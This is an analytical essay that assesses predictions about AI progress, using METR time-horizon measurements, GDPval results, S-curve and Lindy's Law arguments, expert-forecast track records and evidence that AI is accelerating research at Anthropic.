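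METR has begun to test that kind of judgment. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the tests and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI is evaluated, was not surprised but said much more work was needed. Two tasks are very few, and METR's researchers might also find many human proposals unhelpful.

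### Naam's comparison, and the replies to it

Naam goes furthest in arguing that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, and disputes both METR's trend and forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which Schrittwieser recommends. Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, into a METR time horizon at 80% success. This gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the estimate from Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. When Naam compares results for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

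Naam discusses three replies in his addendum, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. This matters because METR never measured the 26.7-hour figure. Naam inferred it from other benchmarks, so the size of the gap depends on how those scores are converted to hours.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam uses. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders cannot tell whether this reply is right, and Naam reasonably blames Anthropic for that.

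The last reply is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible as stated, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% success, and its 80% time horizon would be zero. So the ratios of 33 and 133 are probably too high to take literally. But impossible tasks seem unlikely to explain most of the failures at OpenAI, where agents could not finish 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam seems to be right about the direction of the gap, but its size is much less certain.

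### Did the second prediction come true?

If GDPval is the standard, the prediction came true in December 2025, a year before its deadline. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level" on the test. Graders preferred the professional's work to the model's in 29.1% of comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost as long as fewer than 41.8% were ties.

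The "many industries" part is slightly harder to check, because 70.9% is an average and the 2025 results differed widely between industries. But GPT-5.2 must have reached 50% in at least four of the nine industries, and probably did in more, because the average could not be that high if six or more were below 50%. GDPval samples each industry through a handful of desk jobs, though. If matching experts in manufacturing includes running a production line, nobody has tested it.

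The definition of "match" matters more. A model can produce a document as good as an expert's when someone else has worked out what the document should contain and collected the files. Most employers would also expect an expert to do that preparation, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and hand in work that nobody needs to redo. By this standard the prediction had not come true by early December 2026, and given Epoch's and OpenAI's results, it is unlikely to in the few weeks left.

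Schrittwieser's evidence was GDPval, so the fairest way to score his prediction is on GDPval, where it was correct. It was also fairly safe, because Opus 4.1 was within three points of the 50% line when he wrote. Readers who took it to mean that AI could do the experts' jobs by now were expecting something GDPval doesn't measure.

### What already bears on the third prediction

The third prediction, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks, isn't due until the end of 2027. Strong evidence for it already exists in fields where answers can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

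These results and GDPval are nearly enough to count the prediction as true a year early, if it is read loosely. A stricter reading would require "many tasks" to include a good share of those where people must decide what is worth doing, and METR's two judgment tasks are early evidence that models still trail on such work.

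## Whether the trend can be extended

Schrittwieser's two measurements describe the past. To extend them to 2026 and 2027, he needs the further premise that after years of steady growth it would be "extremely surprising" if the improvements suddenly stopped. This wording makes the premise easier to accept than it should be, because most critics expect growth to slow rather than stop suddenly, and a slowdown would have been enough to make his first prediction wrong. If the doubling time had lengthened from seven months to 14 after GPT-5, the best models would have reached eight hours in about December 2026, nearly six months late, even on METR's revised and more generous figures.

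### Covid and the readers' objections

The comparison with Covid-19 supports only the idea that people react late to steady doubling. Commenters on Hacker News objected that the epidemic levelled off, but Schrittwieser only needed its early phase. A more important difference is that in February 2020 almost the whole population could still catch the virus, so anyone could see that the limit on infections was far away. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much further AI can improve.

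Other commenters suggested what might limit progress. One supposed that people had said the same about airliner speeds in the 1970s. Some argued that companies had already trained their models on nearly all the useful text on the internet, and that newer text contains more and more AI output, including its errors. Others thought that language models have built-in limits because they only predict the next piece of text and cannot learn from experience after training or reason about mathematics. Defenders replied that people had worried about data a year or so earlier, and that models had kept improving with the help of synthetic data and textbooks written by paid experts. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which counts against the claim that they cannot reason about it.

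The best reply in the thread was that the argument doesn't depend on growth continuing forever. Task lengths had followed the trend for more than five years, and one or two more years would take models well past human experts in many fields. That is still a large extrapolation, because at seven months per doubling, task lengths would grow about 11-fold in two years. But to refute the post, critics needed to identify a limit that would slow growth by 2027, and the reasons they gave provide little indication of when growth will slow.

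### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

An S-curve for the time horizon h at date t has the formula:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth stops accelerating. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve nearly matches the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). A much higher ceiling with a later inflection point gives nearly the same early values.

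Two S-curves can start on the same exponential even if one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential reaches five hours, the first curve is at 4.8 hours and the second is at just under five. Claude Opus 4.5 was at about that level, and METR's interval for it ran from under three hours to more than 12. A measurement that rough could not show whether a trend will level off at 100 hours or at 1,000.

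The problem extends beyond S-curves. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's revised data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### The Wharton paper

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to estimate where AI capabilities would level off. They report that METR had considered an S-curve in an appendix but put its inflection point far in the future. They fitted their own S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

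An inflection point in June 2025 implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at that point. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, released two months later, was two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot have been much more than four and a half hours. The data used for the fit ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, and left out Claude Opus 4.5, which came out the same month. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, which is about the curve's ceiling.

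The paper appeared in early February 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts it first among failed predictions of flattening and shows its curve beside the result for the next model released, presumably Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. New tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the paper's ceiling by the same percentage would still leave it at only seven hours, less than half of METR's later estimate for Mythos Preview.

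The S-curve had looked good partly because Ge and colleagues judged the fit by squared errors in the horizon itself. The few longest horizons almost entirely determined the result, and a tenfold error on a 2019 model barely affected it. METR fits its line to logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The S-curve's squared error was 27 and that of METR's line was 340, a comparison Ge and colleagues acknowledge is unfair. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than make their own.

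Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning, which companies began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection point, then levels off. On this view, extending METR's straight line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep coming. The airspeed record, one of Alexander's examples, fits this well. Propellers, turbojets and their successors each reached a limit, and the record kept rising until nobody had a good enough reason to pay for the next technology.

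The two-part model stayed close to METR's line until July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November update shows no flattening. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough had arrived. Their model permits this, which makes it hard to refute and of little use for predicting what will happen in a particular year. A later conference version, *Position*, keeps the claim that the data do not support exponential growth and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

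### How long trends last

Alexander's other examples are official forecasts of birth rates and solar power, in which forecasters kept predicting that a trend would soon level off, but it continued. He chose these forecasts because they failed, and one could make an equally long list of trends that people extended too far, so he also offers a general rule.

He writes that people who understand the process behind a trend should model it. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Suppose a trend is seven years old and we have come across it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between zero and one. The trend will end within two more years only if that fraction is above 7/9, which has a probability of 2/9,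 or about 22%. It has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years.

The rule supports Schrittwieser less than one might expect. When he wrote, METR's trend was about 6.6 years old, counting from GPT-2 in February 2019. That gives a 10% chance that the trend would end before his first deadline and a 25% chance that it would end before his last, at the end of 2027, so an end by then would not be extremely surprising. The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Counting from early 2024, when progress seems to have sped up, the chance that this faster trend would end before the last deadline rises to 57%. These chances include the trend ending by speeding up, which would have helped him.

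Critics reject the assumption that the trend is being observed at a random moment. When a Hacker News commenter argued that a trend at a random point on an S-curve will most likely continue as before, others answered that most of an S-curve is flat, and that the question can't be answered without knowing the curve's parameters. People also tend to make forecasts about a trend while it is steep, so the timing isn't random. Alexander admits to not knowing what the distribution behind the 22% would mean for AI.

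People who expect data or computing power to run out also reject the assumption of ignorance. Astral Codex Ten asks them for their own model, with projections for data centres and algorithms. That seems fair, and *METR Time Horizons* at least gives a mechanism. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing, presumably because a large budget cannot grow tenfold in a year as a small one can. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, but it could still come in 2027.

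### Whether the exponential is in the scale

Another objection is that the exponential depends on the units. Progress that looks exponential in time horizons looks close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because each fixed gain on the index multiplies the horizon by roughly the same factor. Earthquake magnitudes work similarly, with each additional point meaning ten times as much shaking. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so even a steady rise in the number of tasks solved becomes exponential when METR converts it into the time the tasks take humans.

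Treating hours as a linear measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. That would mean ability improved more between these two models than in all the time before. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement was 1.2 doublings, which is fast but plausible.

This objection doesn't undermine Schrittwieser's predictions, because he made them in hours and in comparisons with experts, and a straight line on either scale leads to much the same forecast. It is a bigger problem for the parallel with Covid, because a model with twice the time horizon need not be twice as capable, whereas twice as many infections means twice as many sick people.

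The scale could also make future progress look more explosive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes in an appendix that an AI able to do every task that human experts can would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. Cotra suggests that something like this might happen in practice because a month-long software project usually splits into smaller pieces, so agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself be a two-month task.

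*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 blog post, responds to Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, rather than to Schrittwieser. It objects that Mollick fitted exponential curves to test scores that cannot exceed 100%. His curve for GDPval would have crossed 100% around 21 April 2026, and the gain of 12 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was smaller than any before it. The post concludes that these scores follow S-curves, so the evidence points to slowing progress.

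The first half of that is right, but the second doesn't follow, because gains in a percentage shrink as it nears 100%, even when the odds keep growing at a steady rate. The rise from 71% to 83% doubled the odds in about three months, which is faster than the average on GDPval since GPT-4o.

The same blog post suggests that horizons may be growing because companies let their models run for longer. On one puzzle test, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, against $0.40 for the older o3. Relying on longer runs would limit how far the trend can be extended, because spending per task cannot keep multiplying at that rate for many years. It would not make the predictions false, since Schrittwieser didn't say what a day's work would cost.

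### Do straight lines beat experts?

Schrittwieser expected straight lines on graphs to predict better than most experts. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast is an awkward test of this because it was itself based on a straight line. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half of the 24 hours, and in March Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100. November's reports of tasks that take about a working week are closer to the top of the January range than to the March guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

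Todd (2026) runs a broader test in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
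|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

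These results support Schrittwieser's low opinion of expert forecasts, but not quite his confidence in extending trend lines. In March 2025, Todd had published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and several of those also underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often assumed a rate between the old and new ones. Extending the trend since 2024 would have produced much better forecasts than extending the trend since 2019, but choosing between them in September 2025 required judgment. Schrittwieser used the slower rate in his post.

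Todd's test also covers only one period, in which progress was unusually fast, so anyone who leaned towards optimism would have scored well, whatever their method. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which is closer to what many people mean when they ask whether AI is overhyped.

### When the line gets steeper

A line with a constant slope can also be wrong because progress accelerates. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the team's main finding, that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March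 2024 to October 2025.

The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The problem of scale also applies here, since "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

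Outsiders could easily have missed the change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the unreleased models rule that out. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose faster doubling times had proved a good guide in 2025, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

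METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would require. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

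If better models keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, even the trend line from 2024 will underestimate progress. Cotra's naive extrapolation of an acceleration only about a year old leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. By Alexander's rule, a trend that recent has an even chance of lasting another year.
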